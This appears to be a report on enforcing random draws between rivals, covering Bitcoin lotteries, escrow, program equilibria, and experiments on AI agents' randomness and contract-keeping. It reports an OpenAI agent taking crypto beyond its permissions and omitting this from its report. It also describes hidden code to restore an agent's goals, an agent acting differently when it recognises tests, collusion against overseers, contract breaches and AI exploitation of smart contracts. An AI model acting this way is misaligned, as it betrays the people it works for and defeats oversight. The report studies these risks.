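1. Each player picks a random secret that is either 128 or 129 bits long and publishes its hash. Each also locks up a deposit of 2 bitcoins, which it can recover by publishing the secret. If it hasn't done so by a deadline, the other player can take the deposit.
2. The players check that the two hashes differ. Otherwise A could copy B's hash, wait for B to publish its secret, and then publish the same one.
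3. They put their bets into a joint pot of 2 bitcoins. A can collect the pot if the two secrets have the same length, and B can collect it if they don't.
4. Once the network has confirmed the pot, both publish their secrets and recover their deposits, and the winner takes the pot.

Before the network confirms the pot, either player can back out by spending its bet elsewhere. This does no harm because neither player knows yet who has won. Once the pot is confirmed, a losing player can only refuse to publish its secret, which leaves the pot frozen. The table shows each player's gain or loss in bitcoins when A is honest.

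| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins and B publishes | +1 | −1 |
| B wins and both publish | −1 | +1 |
| B sees that it has lost and refuses to publish | +1 | −3 |

A ends up equally well off whether or not B publishes. Cleve's bound still applies because B can stop the draw from finishing, but doing so now costs B an extra 2 bitcoins.

The deadline has to give honest players enough time to complete the lottery's four rounds of transactions, so the designers set it at five times the longest time the network might need to confirm a transaction. *A formal model of Algorand smart contracts* (2020) proves that a similar lottery on another blockchain gives an honest player at least an even chance of winning, apart from a negligible error.

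With N players, each has to lock up a deposit of N(N − 1) times their bet, or 90 times their bet when there are ten players. Bartoletti and Zunino (2016), in *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin*, proposed a version whose deposit doesn't grow with the number of players. *Zero-Collateral Lotteries in Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2016) and *Tyche* describe lotteries that need no deposits.

### Claim or refund

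In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, Bentov and Kumaresan (2017) build lotteries and other joint computations from one kind of deposit. One party puts down money that another can claim by publishing a particular secret before a deadline. If nobody claims it, the first party gets it back.

Suppose A and B each hold a secret, and the two secrets together give the result of a draw. They might each put down 100 and ask for the other's secret in return. But B could wait for A's deposit, publish its own secret to claim the money, and never make a deposit itself. A would then have paid 100 for B's secret. Bentov and Kumaresan prevent this by changing what B has to publish:

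1. A deposits 100, which B can claim by publishing both secrets by Friday.
2. B deposits 100, which A can claim by publishing A's secret by Thursday.
3. A publishes its secret and takes B's 100.
4. B now knows both secrets, publishes them and takes A's 100.

If both are honest, neither gains nor loses money, and both know the result. If B skips its deposit, A keeps its secret, so B can't claim anything. If B learns in step 3 that it has lost and refuses to go on, A keeps B's 100 and gets its own back after Friday. Bentov and Kumaresan set this penalty equal to the prize in their lottery, so an honest player whose opponent quits in effect wins.

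The number of transactions grows in proportion to the number of players, whereas in the lottery of Andrychowicz and colleagues it grows with the square of the number of players. Bentov and Kumaresan also point out that the method doesn't depend on Bitcoin. A bank that both sides trusted could hold the deposits under the same rules, which would probably suit two governments better.

### Promises that an outsider can check

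An outsider can punish a broken promise only if it can detect the breach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, call a promise ex post verifiable if people can check it by watching what the parties do. This includes a promise to leave the temple after losing a draw, but not a promise to bargain in good faith.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use such promises to help rivals who can't agree on terms because each expects to get its own way. In their example, melting ice opens a sea route between two countries. Each can claim the whole route or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one country claims the whole route, it faces international outrage and does badly, so by default both claim only the disputed part.

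If one country sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both claimed the whole route and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1, leaving them 7 to share, which is the most possible. But each thinks it can get close to 5 without an agreement, and no agreement can give both that much.

The countries can instead agree to play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each country writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have promised to carry out a particular lottery for each pair of words, and the words have no other effect.

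| First country, second country | Default payoffs | Lottery they carry out instead | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce, announce | 2, 2 | 20% default result, 40% (8, −1), 40% (−1, 8) | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announce | 5, 0 | 2/3 chance of (8, −1), 1/3 chance of (−1, 8) | 5, 2 |
| Announce, navy | 0, 5 | 1/3 chance of (8, −1), 2/3 chance of (−1, 8) | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | 1/2 chance of (2, 2), 1/2 chance of a real naval war | −4, −4 |

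Each average payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but this rule gives −4.) The token game therefore gives the countries the same incentives as the real dispute, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries would play it the same way. If so, neither country is worse off on average, and at least one is better off, whatever the default outcome would have been. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a safe Pareto improvement, and it doesn't require the countries to agree on who would have won.

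The agreement still needs enforcement. A country that draws the −1 is supposed to announce a claim to the whole route while its rival's navy does the same. If it claims only the disputed part, the rival alone faces the outrage, and the cheat gets 10 instead of −1. Each country would therefore need to post a bond of at least 11.

The last row is harder to enforce. If both write "navy", the agreement requires a real war half the time, and both would rather call the war off. If they expect to call it off, writing "navy" becomes less dangerous, and they may no longer play as they would have in the real dispute.

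A token game can't guarantee an improvement in the earlier Hawk–Dove dispute over a temple, where a fight is worth −30 to each side. If only A insists, A gets 100 and B gets 0, and no lottery could make one of them better off without hurting the other, so the rule that converts payoffs must leave 100 and 0 unchanged. The rule also has to be a straight line, like the one for the sea route, and a straight line that leaves two values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, including the −30. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same is true of any two-player game where at least two different results can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. The sea route is different because even its peaceful results leave room for improvement.

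Parties that can prove how they would have played could agree to toss a coin whenever both would have insisted, and to leave every other result unchanged. But governments would find it very hard to prove what they would have done.

### What software can't hold

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them according to fixed rules. Rivals for a temple could create a digital certificate of ownership and have the contract transfer it to the lottery winner, but soldiers in the temple could ignore the certificate.

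Computer hardware raises the same difficulty. A contract might award the winner a password for a data centre, but whoever runs the building can change the password or cut the power. Political control is even harder to transfer, because it depends on many officials and soldiers obeying the winner. In all these cases, the outsider needs enough force to make resisting worse for the loser than giving up the stake, but an outsider that strong might keep the stake for itself.

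Software can still hold a bond for a physical stake, as long as the bond is digital money that neither side can access. The contract then needs a reliable report of whether the loser has attacked. In the Bitcoin lottery this is easy, because defection means failing to publish a secret on time, which can be checked on the network. For a temple, somebody has to report what the soldiers did, and a side with 30 at risk might bribe or threaten that person.

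Reporters can also miss attacks. If they would notice only three in four, the bond has to be 40 instead of 30, and a secret sabotage campaign might require a much larger one. False reports are dangerous too, because a loser whose bond is wrongly taken no longer has a financial reason to keep the peace. Taking the whole bond after a small border skirmish would create the same problem, so it would be better for the outsider to take it in stages.

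### Breaking the code

The loser of a lottery may find it easier to exploit a flaw in the smart contract that enforces the result than to fight. Smart contracts protect more than 100 billion dollars in assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that losses from such exploits are often instant and irreversible. A bank or a court, by contrast, can sometimes undo a mistake. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than 120 million dollars from Balancer, a service for trading digital currencies.

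AI agents have become good at finding and using such flaws. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulations, ten AI models between them broke 207 of them. Some of the contracts had been attacked after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have read about those attacks. Three models broke 19 of these contracts, or 56 per cent, and took up to 4.6 million dollars in simulated money. Over the previous year, the amount the leading models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months.

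Someone had already exploited flaws in all of these contracts, so the results don't show how easily an agent could break a typical contract. Xiao and colleagues also tested two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found only two flaws, worth $3,694. But examining each contract with GPT-5 cost just $1.22 on average, so an attacker can afford to try a great many.

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests AI agents on smart contract flaws from professional security reviews. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72 per cent of the flaws but fixed only 41.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, had exploited 31.9 per cent, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*. The exact scores are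 uncertain because the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the supposedly serious flaws couldn't be exploited in practice. Developers have since released stronger models, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger test built from 541 real attacks on nine blockchains.

A contract for a single draw could be much shorter than most of these, and the rivals could have it tested thoroughly. But it might hold billions, which would make it a much more attractive target. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount an attacker could take depended mainly on how much money a contract held, not on how complicated its code was.

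The rivals can't rely on each other to do the testing, because a rival that finds a flaw gains by keeping quiet and using it only if it loses the draw. They should therefore pay outsiders well to look for flaws.

The two sides have to decide whether anyone can change the escrow code after the draw. If nobody can, a flaw found later can't be fixed. If one person can, that person can take the stake. If any change needs both sides' consent, the loser can stop the winner from fixing a flaw.

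### What payment systems for AI agents enforce

Two AI agents competing for digital money could use the Bitcoin lottery without changes. Deposits suit them well because a deposit works whatever name a party uses, while an agent with a bad reputation can often start again under a new name. Bentov and Kumaresan mention this as a weakness of reputation systems in general.

The payment systems that companies have built for agents do less. In x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in 2025, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, the agent sends a signed payment, and the website returns what the agent asked for. The system checks the payment, but the seller could still take the money and return something useless. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, has users sign a record of what they have authorised an agent to buy. The record helps people work out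 who was responsible for a bad purchase, but the protocol doesn't require the seller to post a bond.

An escrow service can hold an agent's payment until someone approves the work. This protects the buyer if the approver is honest. A bond for the temple similarly depends on honest reports about the soldiers.

A payment network also can't verify whether an agent has permission to spend the money. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was assigned to update a trading program and put contracts on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. It had no money for the fees. According to Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*, it searched for wallets with publicly known recovery phrases, checked 362 addresses and spent the balance of one that held enough. Its final report left this out. OpenAI found out only in late September, according to Tom's Guide's *An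 OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

The test money was worthless, but the network accepted the payment because the agent had a valid key, and real networks check keys the same way. If a single key could release a bond, an agent that got hold of it could take the money, whatever the two sides had agreed. Rivals can reduce this risk by requiring several keys, held by different people, for any payment that the draw doesn't trigger automatically.

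## Self-modification and inspectable commitments

Bonds and guards hold the loser of a draw to the result, but they are only as reliable as the outsider in charge of them. A and B wouldn't need an outsider if each could change itself to accept losing a draw and prove to the other that it had done so. Governments can't do this, but software agents might be able to, since they or their owners can rewrite their goals and others can read their code.

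In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives a lottery between two countries for a holy site as one example of a commitment problem. He suggests that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with abilities at least as broad as a person's, might solve the problem by letting rivals inspect copies of them or by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. He also gives several reasons why these methods might fail.

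### Changing goals before the draw

Suppose B's agent modifies itself to dislike fighting after it loses a fair draw. This dislike lowers the value of fighting after a loss by 40, from 30 to -10, so the agent gives up the stake without anyone forcing it to.

An agent normally has good reason to resist changes to its goals, because the changed agent will pursue something else. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an agent would accept such a change if it served the agent's existing goals. This is likely only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. A draw can meet these conditions. B expects 50 from a draw that both sides respect and 30 from the fight it will otherwise get, both judged by its old goals.

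A mere promise to concede wouldn't convince A. But B would do better by only seeming to change than by really changing. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that hides code to restore its old goals later. The changed agent wouldn't want this to happen, but it might not know about the code, because its earlier self could have tampered with its memories. A would then have to search for code that B couldn't report.

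The new goal also needs careful wording. If it rules out only open fighting, B may turn to sabotage. If it makes B accept every result, A can rig the draw. But letting B reject a rigged draw gives B a reason to find signs of rigging whenever it loses.

B should change its goals only if A makes the same change. If A keeps its old goals, B gets nothing when it loses the draw and a fight worth 30 when it wins, an average of 15.

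### Programs that read each other

Before the draw, each side in effect chooses whether to be a party that accepts a loss or one that fights on. A's average payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B would accept a loss | B would fight on |
|---|---|---|
| A would accept a loss | 50, 50 | 15, 65 |
| A would fight on | 65, 15 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each side gets an extra 15 by cheating, whether or not the other cheats, but both are better off if neither cheats than if both do.

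Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can escape the dilemma if they submit computer programs that read each other before acting. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects. A version for the draw would go like this:

1. Compare the rival's program with this one.
2. If they are identical, hold a fair draw and let the winner have the stake.
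3. If they differ, fight.

If both sides submit this program, each can expect 50. If A submits anything else, B's program fights and A gets 30, so neither side gains by switching. The loser of the lottery also can't back out, as long as the program controls what its side does.

Step 2 needs a draw that the two programs share. Tennenholtz's programs could randomise, but only independently. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, shows how this lowers expected earnings in a market with room for one firm. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that enter together earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the programs randomise independently, the best they can both expect is about 2.8, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. If a shared draw picks which one enters, each can expect 5.

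Kalai and colleagues build the draw into the commitment. Each side submits the lottery it wants and a random number between 0 and 1. If the lotteries match, the sum of the two numbers determines the result. If the lotteries differ, each side plays a fallback strategy it chose in advance.

Requiring the two texts to match makes peace fragile, since one extra space in B's program would start a fight. A more flexible program could accept a loss if it can prove that its rival would do the same. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a result by Critch and colleagues that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

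The reason is a theorem by the logician Löb. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The programs' proof system can prove that if the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Duclaux and colleagues have written out the theory of such programs in a form that a computer can check.

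Programs can also test each other by simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise runs a copy of its rival and responds to what the copy does. If that probability is 5 per cent, two such programs will simulate each other in a chain that stops after about 20 steps on average, and both will cooperate. A rival that always fights on after losing would get about 32 against this program, compared with 50 for cooperating. The method also works on programs that are hard to interpret. With three claimants, however, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the number of simulations could grow without limit.

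### Keeping the plan without any modification

Some philosophers think a rational agent can accept a lost draw without being modified. Edward McClennen defended this view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calling it resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, even when a later step looks bad on its own. McClennen contrasted it with a sophisticated agent, which foresees that it would abandon the plan and so never adopts it. Two sophisticated agents fight and get 30 each, while two resolute agents that trust each other hold the draw and expect 50 each.

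A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, has the same structure. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and tells you that it came up tails. It asks you for 100 dollars and explains that on heads it would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, people who would pay can expect to be 4,950 dollars better off on average. The loser of the draw likewise gives up a fight worth 30 in return for a chance to gain 70, even though the other side has already won the draw.

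Critics object that conceding is irrational once B knows it has lost the draw. B would get nothing by conceding and 30 by fighting, and it can no longer change what A believed before the draw. The usual reply is that B had a chance at the whole stake only because A expected it to concede if it lost. An agent known to follow the critics' advice never gets that chance.

The critics can accept this and still say it shows only that being disposed to concede is valuable. If a pill that made people irrational also made them rich, it would be rational to take it, but what they did afterwards would still be irrational. It doesn't matter to A who is right, as long as B will concede. But if B concedes only because it accepts a philosophical argument, it might find a flaw in the argument after losing a province. B would have less reason to reconsider if it had changed its goals.

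The argument for resolute choice also depends on how well A can read B, since A is no perfect predictor. Suppose A judges correctly with probability r whether B would accept a loss, and agrees to the draw only if it thinks B would. A itself would accept a loss. B can then expect

- 30 + 20r if it would accept a loss, and
- 65 − 35r if it would fight on.

B benefits from being willing to accept a loss only if r is above about 64 per cent. Below that, B is better off hoping that A misjudges it.

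### Agents that concede only some of the time

Even accurate inspection can fail if B's agent makes its decisions partly at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a player who can pay to learn how likely another player is to take each action, but not which action it will take. In the main example, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 20. If it steals the money, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If she doesn't lend, both get nothing.

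One might expect the chance of inspection to keep the robot honest, but the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. Alice would still lend to it.
2. He can continue down to about 83 per cent, where lending is worth nothing to her on average.
3. Inspecting such a robot never earns back its cost, so Alice stops inspecting.
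4. Bob then does best with a robot that always steals, so Alice doesn't lend.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that this kind of inspection can't create an equilibrium better for both players in any game where the inspected player sees the other's choice before acting. (They assume that it never picks a response if another would be better for both.)

The loser of a draw is in the robot's position, because it decides whether to concede after its rival has agreed to the draw. If A would accept its own losses, it gains from a draw with any agent that concedes more than about 43 per cent of the time. B therefore has a reason to send an agent that concedes only slightly more often than that, which would make the draw worth about 59 to B and 30 to A. A needs a commitment of its own to insist on an agent that always concedes. Without one, it would be tempted to accept a draw with an agent that concedes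 half the time, because that draw would be worth 32.5 to A. The matching programs provide this commitment because they fight any rival whose text differs from their own.

Inspection can help if Alice has a way to trust the robot only partly. Suppose she can also make a safer loan, which gains each of them 10 if the robot cooperates and costs her only 25 if it steals. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, because below that she would switch to the safer loan. This works only if the robot can't tell which loan it has received. A's equivalent might be to agree to the draw but secretly keep troops near the temple. Kovařík and colleagues proved that working out whether inspection helps in a given game is NP-hard, so there is probably no quick method that works for all large games.

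Perfect prediction would cause a different problem. In another of their examples, Bob protects his profits with a password, and he won't deal with Alice if she can predict it. Similarly, if A could predict the hidden number B's agent chooses in a commit-and-reveal draw, A could win every time. B's agent should therefore use private randomness to choose its number, but not to decide whether to concede.

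### Checking the real agent

B could show A a well-behaved copy and leave the decision to a different agent. To prevent this, a neutral company could run the agent on its own machines, or a secure chip could sign a statement of which code it is running. Either method shows what one machine is running, but not whether B has others. A would need to know about every copy, including any on machines that are switched off, and about any successor that B might build later. Even then, B's government could shut the agent down and send in its soldiers.

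The joint successor that Clifton mentions would solve part of this problem. If both sides handed their forces over to it, A would no longer need to trust B's old code. But both would have to check the successor as they built it, and each could still hold some forces back.

Working out how a trained neural network will behave by inspecting it is much harder than reading Tennenholtz's program. The program is a few lines long, while a large network consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody knows how to determine reliably from them whether the network would concede a province. Comparing texts doesn't help much either, because if A and B use the same network, they know that they will behave alike in the same position, but both might fight on after losing.

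A could instead run a copy of B's network through thousands of lost draws. If the copy conceded in all of 3,000 tests, B would probably refuse to concede in fewer than one in 1,000 real losses, but only if it couldn't tell them from the tests. If B could recognise a test, it could concede there and fight when the temple was really at stake. The two sides could give the decision to a short program outside the network. That program would be easier to check, but it would have to control the soldiers or weapons.

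Imperfect inspection may still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that have only partial information about each other, such as an agent that can question its rival but can't see its code. In their computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AI agents meant to check each other's work could use the same information to collude against the people overseeing them.

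Inspection can also reveal military secrets. Clifton suggests that a party could disclose its strength and its secret technology if its rival agrees to hold a lottery at the resulting odds and not to use the technology against it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves that such conditional disclosure can, under certain conditions, remove the losses from private information. The rival's promise not to use what it has learned would need the same checking as its promise to accept a loss. Alternatively, the two sides could let copies of their agents inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires.

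Clifton also worries that AI systems may become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Making an agent more transparent could also take time, which a rival might use to get ahead.

### Racing to commit first

An agent that can bind itself to accept a loss can probably also bind itself to demand better odds. Suppose A changes its program so that it will agree only to a draw that gives it a 69 per cent chance of winning, and B sees this before making any commitment. Accepting the draw is worth 31 to B and fighting is worth 30, so B accepts.

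B could make the same demand first. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars. An agent that can't bear to get less than 80 will probably get 80 from a flexible opponent, but two such agents get nothing. Clifton calls these incompatible commitments and points out that better inspection doesn't remove them when each side must commit before knowing what the other has done.

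The incentive to take this risk can be very strong. Suppose each side either demands a 69 per cent chance or stays flexible, without seeing the other's choice. Two flexible sides toss a fair coin, and two demanding sides fight. If a side thinks its rival will make the demand with probability p, then

- demanding is worth 30p + 69(1 − p), and
- staying flexible is worth 31p + 50(1 − p).

Demanding is better unless p is above 95 per cent. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random because neither choice is better, they fight about 90 per cent of the time. Demanding 60 per cent is better only if p is below 50 per cent, and in the corresponding equilibrium the two sides fight a quarter of the time. Large demands cause more fights because they leave the side that gives way with hardly more than it would get by fighting.

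One remedy Clifton lists, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, lets an agent refuse unfair offers without always fighting over them. If A demands 69 per cent, B accepts just under 51 per cent of the time and otherwise fights. A then expects slightly less than 50 from its demand, so it would have done better to offer a fair coin toss. B loses only 1 each time it refuses, but it has to commit to this policy before A makes its demand.

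Clifton also suggests that agents adopt a fallback, such as a fair coin toss, for when their demands conflict. If both sides do this, even two greedy agents get 50 each on average. But a side that expects its rival to give way can gain by leaving out the fallback, so the agents may start another race over who will agree to one.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks of AI agents that can bind themselves. It suggests research on limiting agents' power to commit and on letting agents simulate and inspect each other. The matching program combines a promise to accept a loss with a threat, since it accepts losing the draw to a rival with the same text and fights everyone else. A rule that allowed such promises but banned threats would therefore ban this program too.

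## How present AI agents treat random draws

The programs in those proofs simply follow a few lines of code. Most AI agents now run on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and often have to work out what their users want. For two such agents to settle a dispute by lot, they would have to agree to a draw and produce a fair result, and the loser would have to respect it. Researchers have tested in some detail whether agents can choose at random. They have also tested whether agents keep agreements that turn out badly, but not agreements about a draw. The evidence on whether agents will propose or accept a draw comes mainly from one experiment designed for another purpose.

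### Two agents that want the same assignment

That experiment, from *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), simulated a company whose employees have personal AI agents staff two projects. Each project needs one data scientist, and the team has two, Alice and Carol. Bob can work only on the first project and Dan only on the second, so either Alice or Carol has to work with Bob. Each woman's agent can see from private messages that she refuses to, because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. The single place on Dan's project is therefore an indivisible stake.

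The agents get only a broad instruction to handle the staffing. They can post in a channel that Bob's agent also reads, and they claim places on a board that locks after half an hour. When someone turns down a project, Dan's agent presses them to give the actual reason, but the agents also have instructions not to reveal what their employees said in private.

In the main version, Taraz and colleagues ran seven models ten times each, with every agent in a run using the same model. Of the 70 runs, 54 ended without a valid assignment. Both women's agents wanted the place beside Dan in 65 runs, and one of them gave way in only 11 of those.

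Agents sometimes suggested a coin flip to break the deadlock. In 80 runs of a version with stricter secrecy instructions, a message mentioned a coin flip or drawing lots in 11, and the suggestion usually came from Dan's agent. Only two runs got as far as a flip:

- With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Dan's agent announced that the coin had come up heads and that Carol would work with Bob. Carol's agent left its claim on the other project, and the board stayed incomplete.
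- With Kimi K3, Carol's agent had said in writing that it would abide by a coin. It lost and moved to Bob's project.

Two flips are far too few to show how often agents accept a loss. The refusals are more informative. In another Kimi K3 run, Carol's agent told the others that a flip would reopen a decision already made, but in its private reasoning it objected to the 50 per cent chance of working with Bob. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I do not consent to the lot." An agent using GLM-5.3 Flash, which had no secrecy instruction, had decided not to say that a colleague was the problem, but changed its mind because it thought saying so would do much less harm than the flip. In one Qwen3.8 Flash run, the agents argued about how to apply the coin rule and checked the times of each other's messages.

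The agents may have been right to refuse. Keeping someone away from a harasser is a serious interest, and neither woman had authorised her agent to gamble with it. Refusing also did little harm. A fight over a temple hurts both sides, but this deadlock kept both women away from Bob, at least until a manager stepped in. Suppose avoiding Bob is worth 100 to each woman and an incomplete board is a loss of 20 to each. The deadlock is then worth 80 to each, and a coin flip 50. The flip is better only if each woman's loss from the deadlock is more than 50.

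The agents also held out less when their reason for objecting was weaker. In a small side experiment with two models, Alice never ended up with Bob in the eight runs where he had harassed her, but she did in six of the eight runs where she merely disliked his mannerisms and in six of the eight where she disliked his accent. Agents might accept a draw more readily when the objection is less serious, but these runs didn't test that.

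### Whether agents can choose at random

When Dan's agent announced heads, Carol's agent couldn't check the flip from the message. But even an honest agent may be bad at choosing randomly. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents separately decided whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if a set fraction, such as a third, took part. The prompt also contained a long identification number that was irrelevant to the task.

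Models that reasoned before answering used the number anyway. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly took part if the number fell in the lowest third of its range. With random numbers, this rule gives about the right participation rate, but agents that see the same number tend to make the same choice. When four copies shared a number, all four made the same choice in 91 per cent of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88 per cent for Gemini. If the copies had chosen independently at the same rates, all four would have matched in about a fifth of groups.

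The original prompt had not asked the agents to choose randomly. Ezaki and colleagues then told each agent to take part with probability one-third, independently of the others. Copies given the same number in their prompts still all made the same choice in 61 per cent of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 69 per cent for Gemini. When the prompt contained no such number, GPT-6 Sol took part 3 per cent of the time and Gemini never did.

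Deriving a bit from a known number could ruin a coin flip by commit and reveal, which protects a party only if it picks its own bit at random. Suppose A wins if the sum of the two bits is even, and B wins if it is odd. If both parties use copies of one model that derive the bit from the dispute's case number, the bits always match and A wins every time. If only A's agent does this, B can work out A's bit and choose the opposite one, so B wins every time. Using models from different companies may not help. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini models gave the same answer to the same number in more than 90 per cent of cases.

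A bad random choice can also be hard to spot. In another test, the agents had to send a random sample of about 1 per cent of customer requests to a human reviewer. GPT-6 Sol picked 17 out of 1,008, a plausible rate, but all 17 were among the 18 requests with identification numbers in the lowest hundredth of the range. A customer who knew this and could choose the number could avoid review.

When each request included a random number generated outside the model, each of the four models tested followed it in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Agents that need a coin toss should therefore get the result from ordinary code or a public randomness beacon rather than make one up.

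### Why copies choose alike

Two copies of a language model can answer the same prompt differently, but both have the same chance of giving each answer. If one answer is very likely, the copies will nearly always agree, and reasoning can make this worse by leading both to the same rule.

The same three researchers measured how this affects a group's output in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). Nine agents each have one last chance to complete a job on one of two servers. The larger server can take six jobs and the smaller one two. Every agent sees evidence that the larger server has just recovered from a failure. With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose the larger server, so the group completed about six jobs when it could have completed eight. An agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain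 to succeed, instead of having a two-in-three chance.

Ezaki and colleagues then put a random number in each prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
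| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol used its random number to decide what to do, much as in a lottery. In a related test with numbers between 0 and 1, it never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, but chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. It did worse with a shared number because whole groups made the same choice. They had no agreed rule for using the number, like the one for the public coin in the Hawk–Dove game.

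GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the draw every time when the prompt specified which numbers meant which server. But an agent that went to the smaller server gave up little or nothing, so this doesn't show that it would give up something valuable to it.

### Agreeing without talking

Two agents might not need a draw if both saw the same claimant as the natural winner. Game theorists call an outcome that stands out to everyone a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the version closest to a dispute without communication, the models had to match an unknown partner's answer. The main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where several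 answers depended on culture.

More reasoning didn't help. The model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then picked an answer by its position, such as the first on the list. Models from the same family matched each other more often because their answers varied less. This lack of variety can help when the aim is to agree, even though it spoils a random choice.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found much worse results where no answer stands out. In their simplest game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, or signal for free with a lamp whose meaning they have never agreed on. Paying is the sensible choice, but Gemini 3 Pro assumed that a lit lamp meant a cat, while GPT-5.2 assumed it meant a dog, and each treated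 its own reading as the natural one.

The agents did worse when they were told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light. The agents did better when Hayler and colleagues gave them a shared set of written principles for coordinating. Two agents that agree to toss a coin should likewise write down what heads means, even if they are copies.

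### Keeping agreements that turn out badly

The loser of a draw has to keep an agreement that no longer benefits it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with supply contracts that nobody enforces. A customer pays a caterer in instalments over 11 weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals. The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with a programmed partner that kept the contract as long as they did.

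The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the meals. By then it had nothing more to gain from the caterer, just as the loser of a single draw has nothing more to gain from the winner. In one game, Claude Opus 5 as the caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

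The models broke contracts even when these were easy to keep, so difficulty can't explain most of the breaches. But the prompt had told them to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13 per cent. An owner can make an agent much more reliable by adding a sentence or two to its prompt. But agents usually earned less with these instructions, so an owner may prefer to leave them out. A rival would have to see the prompt to know whether they were included.

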